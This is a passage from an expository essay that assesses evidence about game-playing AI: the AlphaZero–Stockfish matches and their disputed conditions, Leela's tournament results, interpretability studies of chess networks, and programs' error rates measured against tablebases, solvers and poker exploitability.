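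Suppose that AlphaGo had an 80% chance of winning game 2 after an ordinary good move at move 37, and an 82% chance after a brilliant one. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing the result should, after seeing AlphaGo win, raise the probability that the move was brilliant from 50% to 50.6%. Even after a mistake that cut its chances to 70%, AlphaGo would still probably have won. To detect a difference between 80% and 82% by the usual statistical standards, a tester would need to play about 6,000 games from that position with each move.

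Move 37 could also have helped AlphaGo win without being especially good. Lee had about 95 minutes left and spent 12 to 15 of them on his reply, and Yoo blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made after his main time had run out. Regan thought the move was a psychological blow even though it did not win the game. An equally surprising bad move might have had some of the same effect.

In game 5, AlphaGo's move 48 looked to Redmond like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. Google's report said it might instead have been a creative and effective new move. AlphaGo won the game, which is consistent with both descriptions.

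Google DeepMind's web page credits both moves with helping to win their games. The claim is well supported for move 78, because AlphaGo made its mistake in direct reply to that move. For move 37, the evidence shows only that AlphaGo played a good move and later won.

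## AlphaZero against Stockfish, 2017 and 2018: disputed match conditions

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten the chess engine Stockfish in a 100-game match. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 and drew 25 with the white pieces, which move first, and won 3 and drew 47 with black. Both programs were far stronger than any human player, so experts argued more about the match conditions, which DeepMind had chosen, than about the moves.

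The preprint by Silver and colleagues drew attention partly because AlphaZero had learned so quickly. It started from random play and overtook Stockfish four hours into a nine-hour training run. During those hours, 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural-network arithmetic, generated the self-play games. Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and chess master, pointed out in The Register's *Checkmate* that one chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. The four-hour figure also came from games at one second a move, whereas the programs had a minute a move in the match.

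Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, wrote in a comment published in the journalist Peter Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* that the results by themselves were "not particularly meaningful" because of the way DeepMind had set up Stockfish and the clock. Romstad did not dispute that AlphaZero played superhuman chess, and thought it could have become stronger with more work.

### What the settings cost Stockfish

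A chess engine often reaches the same position through different orders of moves. To avoid repeating its analysis, Stockfish stores its findings about each position in a block of memory called a hash table. Its threads, which are searches running in parallel, also share results through this table. In the match, 64 threads shared a one-gigabyte table. Romstad said the table was far too small, and that hardly anyone had tested Stockfish with so many threads.

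In the forum thread *Alpha Zero*, BB+ calculated that Stockfish's hash table would fill up a third of the way through each one-minute search, even if Stockfish stored only one position in ten. H.G. Muller replied that this hardly mattered. By Muller's rule of thumb, doubling the table makes a search about 6% faster, which adds 5 to 8 Elo points, and the gains stop once the table is large enough. BB+ answered that Google could easily have provided 64 GB, which would be six doublings, or 30 to 45 points by BB+'s estimate.

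Mark Lefler estimated that the small hash table lost Stockfish about 50 Elo points, because Stockfish stores more positions than BB+ had assumed and its threads depend on the table. Muller's later figures imply that about 4 GB would have been enough. That is two doublings from 1 GB, which would make the loss 10 to 16 points. Muller and Lefler agreed that someone should measure the effect, but nobody in the thread had done so.

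The fixed minute per move also handicapped Stockfish. Engines normally get one allotment of time for the whole game, and Stockfish's developers had worked hard to make it use more of that time at critical points. Romstad thought the fixed minute weakened Stockfish significantly, but gave no figure. The limit probably hurt AlphaZero less, because its time management was crude. Even in the later match, it used a twentieth of its remaining time on each move, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

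DeepMind used Stockfish 8, which was a year old. Lefler guessed that the current development version was about 40 points stronger. Muller defended the choice, noting that Stockfish 8 was the latest official release and had won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main public tournament for engines. That defence is reasonable, but the result applied only to Stockfish 8.

Stockfish also played without an opening book, a stored list of good opening moves that engines often use in competition. According to Klein (2017), in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest". Nakamura thought AlphaZero would have won anyway, but by a smaller margin. Larry Kaufman, who advised the team behind the rival engine Komodo, argued that AlphaZero had in effect built its own book during training. Muller disagreed, saying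 that AlphaZero had learned chess in general and used that knowledge to find opening moves during the game, as any engine could try to do.

Silver and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem by playing another 100 games from each of the 12 most popular human openings. AlphaZero won all 12 matches. But BB+ noted that AlphaZero had discovered and practised these same openings in training, and wanted a test on independently chosen openings. Lefler also wanted Stockfish to have endgame tablebases.

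AlphaZero's lead was about 100 points. Lefler's guesses for the old version and the small table add up to 90, and Lefler thought the missing book could account for the rest. Muller had already told BB+ that the exact size of the lead was irrelevant, because a program that won 28 games and lost none had to be at least as good as the Stockfish it played.

### Comparing unlike hardware

AlphaZero used thousands of TPUs only in training, and played Stockfish on a single machine with four TPUs. Stockfish ran 64 threads on a computer more powerful than an ordinary laptop. Nakamura confused training with play when he complained that AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop.

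Even so, four TPUs can do far more arithmetic than the processors Stockfish used. BB+ guessed that the advantage was at least a hundredfold and thought it was worth 200 points or more. Muller answered that a TPU is a single chip with about as many transistors as other large chips, and that it does more multiplications because nearly all its transistors are devoted to multiplying. Each program would run far more slowly on the other's hardware, and Stockfish might not run on a TPU at all. BB+ accepted that electrical power was the fairest basis for comparison, if there was one, and estimated that the two machines used similar amounts.

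Romstad said the match compared "apples to orangutans". DeepMind could resolve the objections about Stockfish's memory and version with a rematch, since more memory or a newer version would have made Stockfish stronger without changing AlphaZero. The hardware objection would remain, because running both programs on the same hardware would severely weaken one of them.

### The 2018 rerun

DeepMind played a new match in early 2018, with Stockfish 8 set up as it had been for the 2016 TCEC final. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the match that December in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*).

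| | 2017 match | 2018 main match |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Threads | 64 | 44, on 44 processor cores |
| Hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | none reported | up to six pieces |
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero's chips | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
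| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo lead | about 100 | about 52 |

AlphaZero's lead was much smaller in the second match, when Stockfish had better conditions. If we treat the games as independent, the plausible range for the lead is about 68 to 134 Elo points in the first match and 44 to 60 in the second. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, and Romstad had predicted more draws under normal conditions. But DeepMind changed the memory, threads, tablebases and clock all at once, so we can't determine from the two matches how much any one of them had weakened Stockfish. Longer thinking time alone could also have produced more draws.

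The chess news site ChessBase reported the rerun as roughly the same result as before, with a performance of +104 Elo. That would require a score of about 64.5%. The wins and losses in the *Science* paper give 57.45% and a lead of 52 points, so ChessBase's figure is wrong, and happens to be twice the correct one. (The same article gives the size of the 2017 hash table as 32 megabytes, although the preprint says one gigabyte.)

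AlphaZero led by only 52 Elo points, despite winning 26 games for every one it lost, because draws pull the score towards 50%. Silver and colleagues note that draws compress the Elo scale in chess compared with Go. The six losses are consistent with the unbeaten run in 2017, since a program that loses 0.6% of its games has a 55% chance of playing 100 games without a loss.

### Newer versions, opening books and less time

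DeepMind also tested the other objections in separate matches. One was against a development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, close to what became Stockfish 9. Pete (2018) reported in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that AlphaZero won with results virtually identical to those against Stockfish 8. If the newer version had been 40 points stronger against AlphaZero, as Lefler's guess suggests, the lead should have shrunk from 52 points to about 12.

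A participant in the forum thread *Alphazero news* suggested that AlphaZero's lead might not shrink, because developers measure Stockfish's progress against a pool of similar engines. A gain of 50 or 100 points against that pool need not carry over to an opponent that plays differently. The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave made an observation about the 2017 games that fits this explanation. He told Doggers that in most of AlphaZero's wins, Stockfish rated its own position as fine for about 20 moves before the position collapsed. More speed or memory would not necessarily correct such a misjudgement. However, DeepMind had selected the ten games it published, and all of them were wins for AlphaZero.

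For the match against Stockfish with an opening book, DeepMind chose Cerebellum. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, explained the choice in comments reprinted in *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019). He said critics could have found a bad line in any book and accused DeepMind of choosing that book because of it, so the team used one that Stockfish itself had generated. AlphaZero won the match, but Stockfish won a substantial number of games as White.

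The book was not the only cause of those wins. Stockfish would have repeated the same book moves, so DeepMind made AlphaZero vary its openings to avoid duplicate games. Lai, writing as matthewlai in *Alphazero news* (2018), explained that AlphaZero chose at random among moves whose estimated value was within one percentage point of the best. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this made AlphaZero lose more games.

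DeepMind also answered BB+'s request for independently chosen openings. AlphaZero played 100 games from each of the 50 openings used in the 2016 TCEC final, 50 as White and 50 as Black. It won overall but lost more often than it did from the normal starting position. Both engines evaluated many of these openings as unbalanced, so some of the losses came from positions that were already bad.

AlphaZero lost one of these games in 22 moves as Black. The organisers had set the first eight moves, a line of the French Defence, so AlphaZero chose only 13 moves itself. Klein had noted a year earlier that AlphaZero played the French less and less as its training went on, so it may have had little practice in such positions. One game can't establish this, and AlphaZero's overall win from the TCEC openings shows that any such weakness was limited.

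The matches with unequal time came closest to dealing with the hardware objection. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. Giving a program a tenth of the time is roughly equivalent to running it on hardware a tenth as fast, so AlphaZero could have won without a tenfold speed advantage, but not without a thirtyfold one. Someone who agrees with BB+ that the real advantage was at least a hundredfold can still argue that Stockfish made better use of its hardware.

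The *Science* paper made AlphaZero's hardware easier to judge by comparing the speed of each TPU to that of a Titan V, a graphics card on general sale. ChessBase added that a newly released $1,200 card performed almost as well. AlphaZero's machine also had 44 ordinary processor cores, the same number as Stockfish's, but most of them were idle during play, according to matthewlai.

The rerun resolved the complaints about memory, threads and the fixed minute per move. AlphaZero also beat a newer Stockfish and one with an opening book. However, Stockfish 10 was out by the time the paper appeared, and McGourty thought that version might do better.

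### Leela and the open tournaments

DeepMind ran every game itself. It eventually published 210 games against Stockfish, including losses, which partly addressed Collados's complaint that the first paper had shown only successes. But outsiders still could not play against AlphaZero. When a participant in the *Alphazero news* thread said that many people would not be satisfied with in-house testing, matthewlai replied that AlphaZero was too closely tied to Google's systems to release without a lot of work. Lai thought it mattered more that DeepMind had published its algorithms in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

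Volunteers had already started Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, an open-source project that reproduced AlphaZero for chess by spreading the work over many people's computers (Haque, 2021). Romstad had suggested in 2017 that only a volunteer network of this kind could give hobbyists the computing power such programs need. Leela's results can show whether the published method produces a very strong engine when other people use it. They can't confirm that AlphaZero scored 155 wins to 6, because Leela is a different program with different training.

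Leela competed in TCEC, where neither DeepMind nor the Stockfish team set the conditions. Each season's two best engines play a 100-game final. According to the African Chess Confederation, top engines draw so often from balanced positions that the organisers start many games from openings that clearly favour one side, and each engine plays both sides of every opening. If both engines win with the favoured side, the pair ends 1–1, so an engine wins the pair only if it does better than its opponent did with the same side.

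Leela met Stockfish in four finals between late 2018 and mid-2020. Uski's forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) lists Leela's scores as 49.5, 53.5, 52.5 and 46.5 points out of 100. Chance could account for each margin, and Leela's total was 202 points out of 400, almost exactly half.

*Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports that Leela won a separate 200-game final in 2020 by 106 to 94. Only 26 of those games had a winner, so Leela won 19 and lost 7. Equally strong engines would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 3% of the time.

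Leela's results support a more modest claim than the one in DeepMind's headlines. Starting from only the rules, the method produced an engine about as strong as the best Stockfish of the day. This doesn't contradict AlphaZero's 52-point lead, because Leela was playing later and stronger versions of Stockfish. Nor did it end the argument about hardware, because Leela runs on graphics cards. One participant in Uski's thread was still complaining in April 2026 about how much graphics power the organisers gave Leela.

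Stockfish's developers had no reason to protect DeepMind's reputation, so their adoption of a neural evaluation in August 2020 was a different kind of confirmation. But they took only part of AlphaZero's design and kept their own search. Stockfish had also returned to the top before it added the network. *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that it beat Leela by 53.5 to 46.5 in the TCEC final that ended in July 2020.

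### The leading engines in 2026

Stockfish has won every TCEC season since then. In the Season 29 final, which ended in April 2026, it beat a relative newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. This was its twelfth season title in a row and its nineteenth overall, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish lost more games than in the 2016 final, when version 8 lost only 8 of 100, but that doesn't mean it had become less reliable, because unbalanced openings make both engines lose more often.

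Leela missed the 2026 final, but Uski points out that it scored 50% against Stockfish in that season's league stage. Another participant answered that the league has too few games for the result to count. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that Leela finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 in an earlier TCEC event with many more entrants, drawing their match and doing better than Stockfish against the weaker engines.

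Stockfish won the 2026 TCEC final and also led a hobbyist's tournament from around the same time. In the standings Kovaci posted in *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, Stockfish 18 led with 65.6% after 276 games, the previous version of Stockfish had 61.7%, and the best version of Reckless had 55.4%. Anyone can download these engines for free and repeat such a test, which has never been possible with AlphaZero.

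## What people have learned from AlphaZero and Go programs

Professional players began learning from the programs before anyone could explain how they worked. They replayed the programs' games, analyzed their own positions with engines, and copied what seemed to work.

Go players memorise standard corner sequences called joseki. In a 2020 interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver said that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only from self-play, rediscovered the human joseki during 40 days of training and then dropped some of them in favour of its own. He said that top players now study the program's versions. Silver helped build the program, so measurements of professional games are better evidence of how much professional play has changed.

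### Professional Go from 1980 to 2026

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed about 150 professional games from each four-year period since 1980. They measured tension, their term for how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. For each position, they used KataGo to predict which player would end up with each point. They then added a stone at a random empty point, ran KataGo again, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. From these links they calculated a single number, which is high when many parts of the board depend on each other. They averaged this number over games and summed it over the first 200 moves.

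Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, then settled at a higher level than before the rise. A straight line accounts for 64% of the variation between the four-year averages (p = 0.002), which measures how closely they follow a steady rise, not how large the rise was. Since 2016, tension in professionals' games has been close to that in games played by the program Leela Zero, which have slightly more tension in the middle of the game.

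Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise in tension to learning from AI. Their best argument is that stronger human players generally have less tension in their games than weaker ones, so ordinary improvement should have lowered it. The timing fits less well, because the rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They note that programs such as Crazy Stone had recently improved when the rise began. But they had no comparison group of professionals who avoided computers, so something else may have started the trend.

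Tension is higher in beginners' games and in random play than in professional games, so more tension doesn't mean better play. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human error rates rise through the late middle of the game, as fights accumulate, while those of tournament engines stay low. Professionals now play more complicated positions but still handle them less well than engines do.

Play may also have become less varied. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research that linked exposure to AI in board games with better and more novel moves, but also with convergence on fewer patterns. For example, if professionals once used ten openings and now used only two new ones learned from an engine, their openings would be more novel but less varied.

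Players who copy an engine may copy a preference that has little to do with the quality of the moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared four separate training runs of the program. Many experts consider Black's two main replies in the Ruy Lopez opening equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of 86–89%, and the other two gave the other reply 89–93%. Someone who studied only one of these networks could easily conclude that one reply was much better.

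### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

People can copy AlphaZero's moves without knowing why they work. To find out what AlphaZero had learned, McGrath and colleagues examined its network's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes from a position. They took up to 100,000 positions from human games and used ordinary code to label each one with familiar concepts, such as whether a player has two bishops or how safe the king is. They then trained a linear probe to predict each label from a layer's activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If it predicts the label accurately on new positions, that layer contains information about the concept in a simple form.

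The researchers repeated this for every layer and at many points in training. Many concepts were hard to detect until about step 32,000 of a million, and then quickly became easy. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the authors, independently studied games between versions of the program. He thought the version from step 16,000 misjudged the value of pieces, the version from step 32,000 had largely fixed this, and later versions mainly improved at attack and king safety. The probes and other measurements suggested a similar order.

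A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses the information to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues also searched the activations automatically for patterns, and could not explain most of those they found in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network of grandmaster strength. They detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. Human concepts therefore seem to describe these networks worst in the layers closest to the decision.

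### Extracting new concepts

If some of AlphaZero's knowledge has no human name, researchers can't label examples of it in advance. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues found a way around this in a 2023 preprint, later published in *PNAS* as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero used and human players did not, and teach them to grandmasters.

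They treated a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, which in practice means a list of weights, one for each activation. As with a linear probe, the weighted sum is a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line it had considered from the same position. If a concept explains the choice, it should score higher along the preferred line. With v for the weights, z⁺ for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the worse one, the calculation is

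minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ after every move

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (4, 1, 2) on the preferred line and (1, 3, 2) on the worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 4 and 1, so they satisfy the condition using a single activation. Minimising the total weight favours such simple answers. Weights of zero would also satisfy the condition as written, so the calculation needs some way to exclude them. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added comparisons with worse lines that branched off later, to make an accidental match less likely.

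Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This focused the search on concepts AlphaZero had learned late in training. They then filtered the candidate concepts in two ways.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. As the student, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on others. It learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. However, training on a concept's examples also improved the student's play in random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of the benefit may have come from the examples being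 good teaching material in general.

The second filter tested whether a concept was new. The researchers found the directions that best described the activations from human games, and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The filter can show that a concept is less typical of human games, but not that it is unknown to grandmasters, who might know an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

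### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

The four participants were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and each grandmaster had a different set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

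| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47% correct. (The article gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, but the scores work out to 9.) Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

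Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The 13 concepts produced eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. These results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still evidence of improvement, but it is much weaker than it would be with the reported standard error.

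It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random, but with only four puzzles per concept in each round, the last round could well have been easier by chance. The grandmasters might also have just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. A control group that studied surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the tested concepts could have shown whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or only to expect strange moves. The article describes a comparison of this kind for the network students, but not for the grandmasters.

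One of the puzzles illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. A participant chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, though the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6.

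A grandmaster can follow that explanation, but it is harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves improving the placement of pieces and exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but they admit that the exact connection may not be clear. The participant who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. People may therefore learn to use some of AlphaZero's ideas before anyone can explain them.

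### Looking ahead inside Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network that proposes Leela's moves only recognises familiar patterns or also works out what will happen next. They studied it with the search turned off, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the activations for a single square with activations from a slightly altered position. The square where the player would move a piece on the turn after the current move was unusually important. Interfering with it at one layer reduced the odds of the correct current move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Interfering with most other squares had much less effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers changed the activations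 and saw the output change. They also trained a probe that predicted that later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they used a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues did not work out the exact procedure, and they chose puzzles in which looking ahead was especially likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line, but that this varied greatly with the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke Leela's computation into simpler components and traced recognisable tactical ideas through them in a detailed case study.

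Even so, a network that contains a sound procedure can still play a bad move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the same Leela network by reading out the move each layer would produce if it were the last. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found was working in these positions too. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

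The correct move in these puzzles was usually a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safe play, which is sensible in most positions but was wrong in these. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. That supports their explanation, although the adjustment might make the network play worse in other positions. In normal play, Leela's search can correct some of these mistakes.

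None of these studies used its findings to certify that a program was reliable. The network missed a mate in two in roughly 2,000 of these positions, which someone who had seen only the evidence of look-ahead might not have expected. Sandmann and colleagues could identify the failures because the puzzles had known solutions.

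## Chess endgames and poker: programs measured against exact answers

Counting an engine's mistakes, and not just its losses, requires positions with known answers. Chess endgames provide millions of them, because a tablebase gives the correct result of every position it covers. In poker, researchers can sometimes calculate how much a perfect opponent would win from a program, even if nobody plays that well.

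### Building a tablebase backwards from checkmate

To build a tablebase, a computer first lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It marks each checkmate as a loss for the player to move. It then applies two rules over and over:

- A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position marked as a loss for the opponent.
- A position is a loss if the player has legal moves and all of them lead to positions marked as wins for the opponent.

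When applying the rules marks no new positions, the remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force checkmate from them. Plaat calls this method retrograde analysis.

Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on h8, and Black has only a king on b8. If it is Black's move, this is checkmate. One step earlier, the rook was on h1 and it was White's move. That position is a win for White, because the rook can go to h8. One step before that, Black's king was on a8 and it was Black's move. That position is a loss for Black, because the king can only go to b8.

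A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the smaller tablebases have to be built first. Their size increases quickly with the number of pieces. King, queen and rook against king and queen, just one of many five-piece endings, has about 122 million different legal positions. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man nevertheless completed a free seven-piece tablebase, and the chess site Lichess put it online, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

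### Leela's mistakes in solved endgames

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela, the open-source reproduction of AlphaZero, on nine endings with three or four pieces. They used every position in which the choice of move could affect the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win. Haque's 2021 master's thesis, also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, added a random 1% sample of the five-piece ending mentioned above.

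| Pieces | Positions tested | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes, 400 visits | Mistakes, 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54,031 | 0.009% | none | none |
| 4 | 20.6 million | 0.23% | 0.0035% | 0.0004% |
| 5 | 830,716 | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.028% |

Training and search both greatly reduced mistakes. An early version of the network, trained for only 60 updates and playing without search, chose wrongly in about 10% of the four-piece positions. With the fully trained network and a search of 1,600 visits, Leela made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, or about one in 230,000.

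In the five-piece ending, the rate was one in 3,600. Part of that increase comes from Haque's choice of a hard ending. Extending the trend to the middle of a game, with 20 or more pieces on the board, would be a guess. These error rates also don't describe tournament play, because Leela searches far more than 1,600 positions a move in tournaments and the study gave equal weight to every position, including many that would hardly ever arise in a game.

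More search usually corrected the network, but not always. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4. Both pawns can then become queens, but White's queen gives a series of checks and captures Black's queen. Moving the king to b3 only draws.

Leela's network gave the pawn move a probability of 35.6%, slightly above the king move's 34.8%. But its estimate of White's chances was higher after the king move, and the search depends more on such estimates as it continues. With 400, 800 or 1,600 visits, Leela therefore chose the king move and gave up the win. At about 2,200 visits the search reached the positions in which White captures the queen, and from 2,700 visits it chose the pawn move.

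Haque found a more extreme case among the five-piece positions. Leela selected a winning move for the first 36 visits of its search, then selected moves that only drew until about 80,000 visits. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a known forced checkmate that Leela had not found even after examining 60 million positions.

The length of the solution poorly predicted where the network would make mistakes. Leela's network picked a correct first move without any search in the longest win in the five-piece ending, which takes 131 moves counting both sides. When Haque and colleagues grouped positions by their distance from checkmate, the network made more mistakes in groups that contained few positions, even when checkmate was close. It may have seen too few such positions in training, but the researchers did not examine the training games to check.

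Different engines also have different weaknesses. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines without search on endings with three to five pieces. Leela made fewer mistakes in most of the four-piece endings, and Stockfish made fewer in most of the five-piece endings. When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Stockfish missed only 0.26% of the wins. But in 87% of those misses, White was already attacking the pawn, which human players rarely fail to take. Searching 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four endings where the researchers tried it. They set the engines to a rating of 2850, well below full strength, so the comparison can't show which engine plays endgames better in a tournament.

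### Winning often and playing perfectly

Before researchers solved awari, an African board game in which players move seeds around a row of pits, people assumed its two best programs were almost perfect. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that the solution showed the programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. A program this inaccurate can still win nearly every game if its opponents make more mistakes or can't exploit the ones it makes.

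Husna and Müller looked for similar gaps in KataGo. In some Go endgames, safe stones have divided the board into small, separate areas, so an exact solver can analyse each area and combine the results. The researchers took 22 such puzzles from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

With a strong network and no search, KataGo chose a winning move in 58% of the puzzles. With a search of 100 visits, it chose one in 74%. As the researchers increased the search to 102,400 visits, its accuracy rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, only one move won, so the correct estimate of that move's chance of winning was 100%. KataGo never gave any move more than a 40% chance and spent nearly all its later visits on a losing one.

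KataGo did much better on 126 easier positions, where it chose correctly 98.3% of the time with 100 visits. But when it played these positions out against the solver, with 500 visits a move, it kept the win in only 90.8% of games. Winning a game requires a series of correct moves, and if KataGo makes a mistake that loses the win, a perfect opponent never gives it back.

For *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), Kong, Ram and Yu trained small AlphaZero-style programs on two games for which they had exact solvers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, they take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below and to the right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

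The Connect Four program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in 60 games against itself, but every game contained at least one mistake. The first mistake usually came within the first two moves. In positions reached by random moves, the match rate fell to 59%. The solver scores a quick win above a slow one, so some of these mistakes may have been slower wins. In Chomp, the program matched the solver on 61% of moves on a 9×10 board and 47% on a 10×11 board.

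On square Chomp boards, the program found every winning move in the games that Kong and colleagues checked. Square boards have a simple solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Someone who tested only square boards could have concluded that the program had mastered Chomp.

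Kong and colleagues then gave the program some of the solver's answers during training. On the 10×11 board, it played 60 games out of 60 without a mistake, but from random positions on the same board, it chose correctly in only 29 of 35. Its perfect games had covered only the positions that good play reaches from the start. The study compared these programs with solvers, not people, so it doesn't show that they were superhuman. However, a stronger program could have the same gap.

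### How much a perfect opponent could win

A poker player who always did the same thing with the same cards would be easy to read, so good strategies include some randomness. Researchers therefore judge a whole strategy by its exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent who knows the strategy but can't see the player's cards could win against it on average.

Suppose, for example, that a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. No other strategy does better, so the program's exploitability is 0.25. But the program would itself gain an average of 0.25 points a round against someone who always played scissors. Results against one opponent therefore don't reveal a program's exploitability. A program that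 chose each option a third of the time would have an exploitability of zero.

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five others, with four rounds of betting. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of each bet. That leaves about 10¹⁴ decision points, few enough for a computer to calculate the best possible reply to a strategy. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, a program whose strategy took more than 900 years of processor time to compute. They calculated that a perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (a forced bet at the start of each hand) per hand from it.

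Bowling's team called the game "essentially solved" because someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not reliably distinguish an advantage this small from luck. This result is stronger than any number of victories because it limits what any opponent can win on average, including opponents nobody has thought of.

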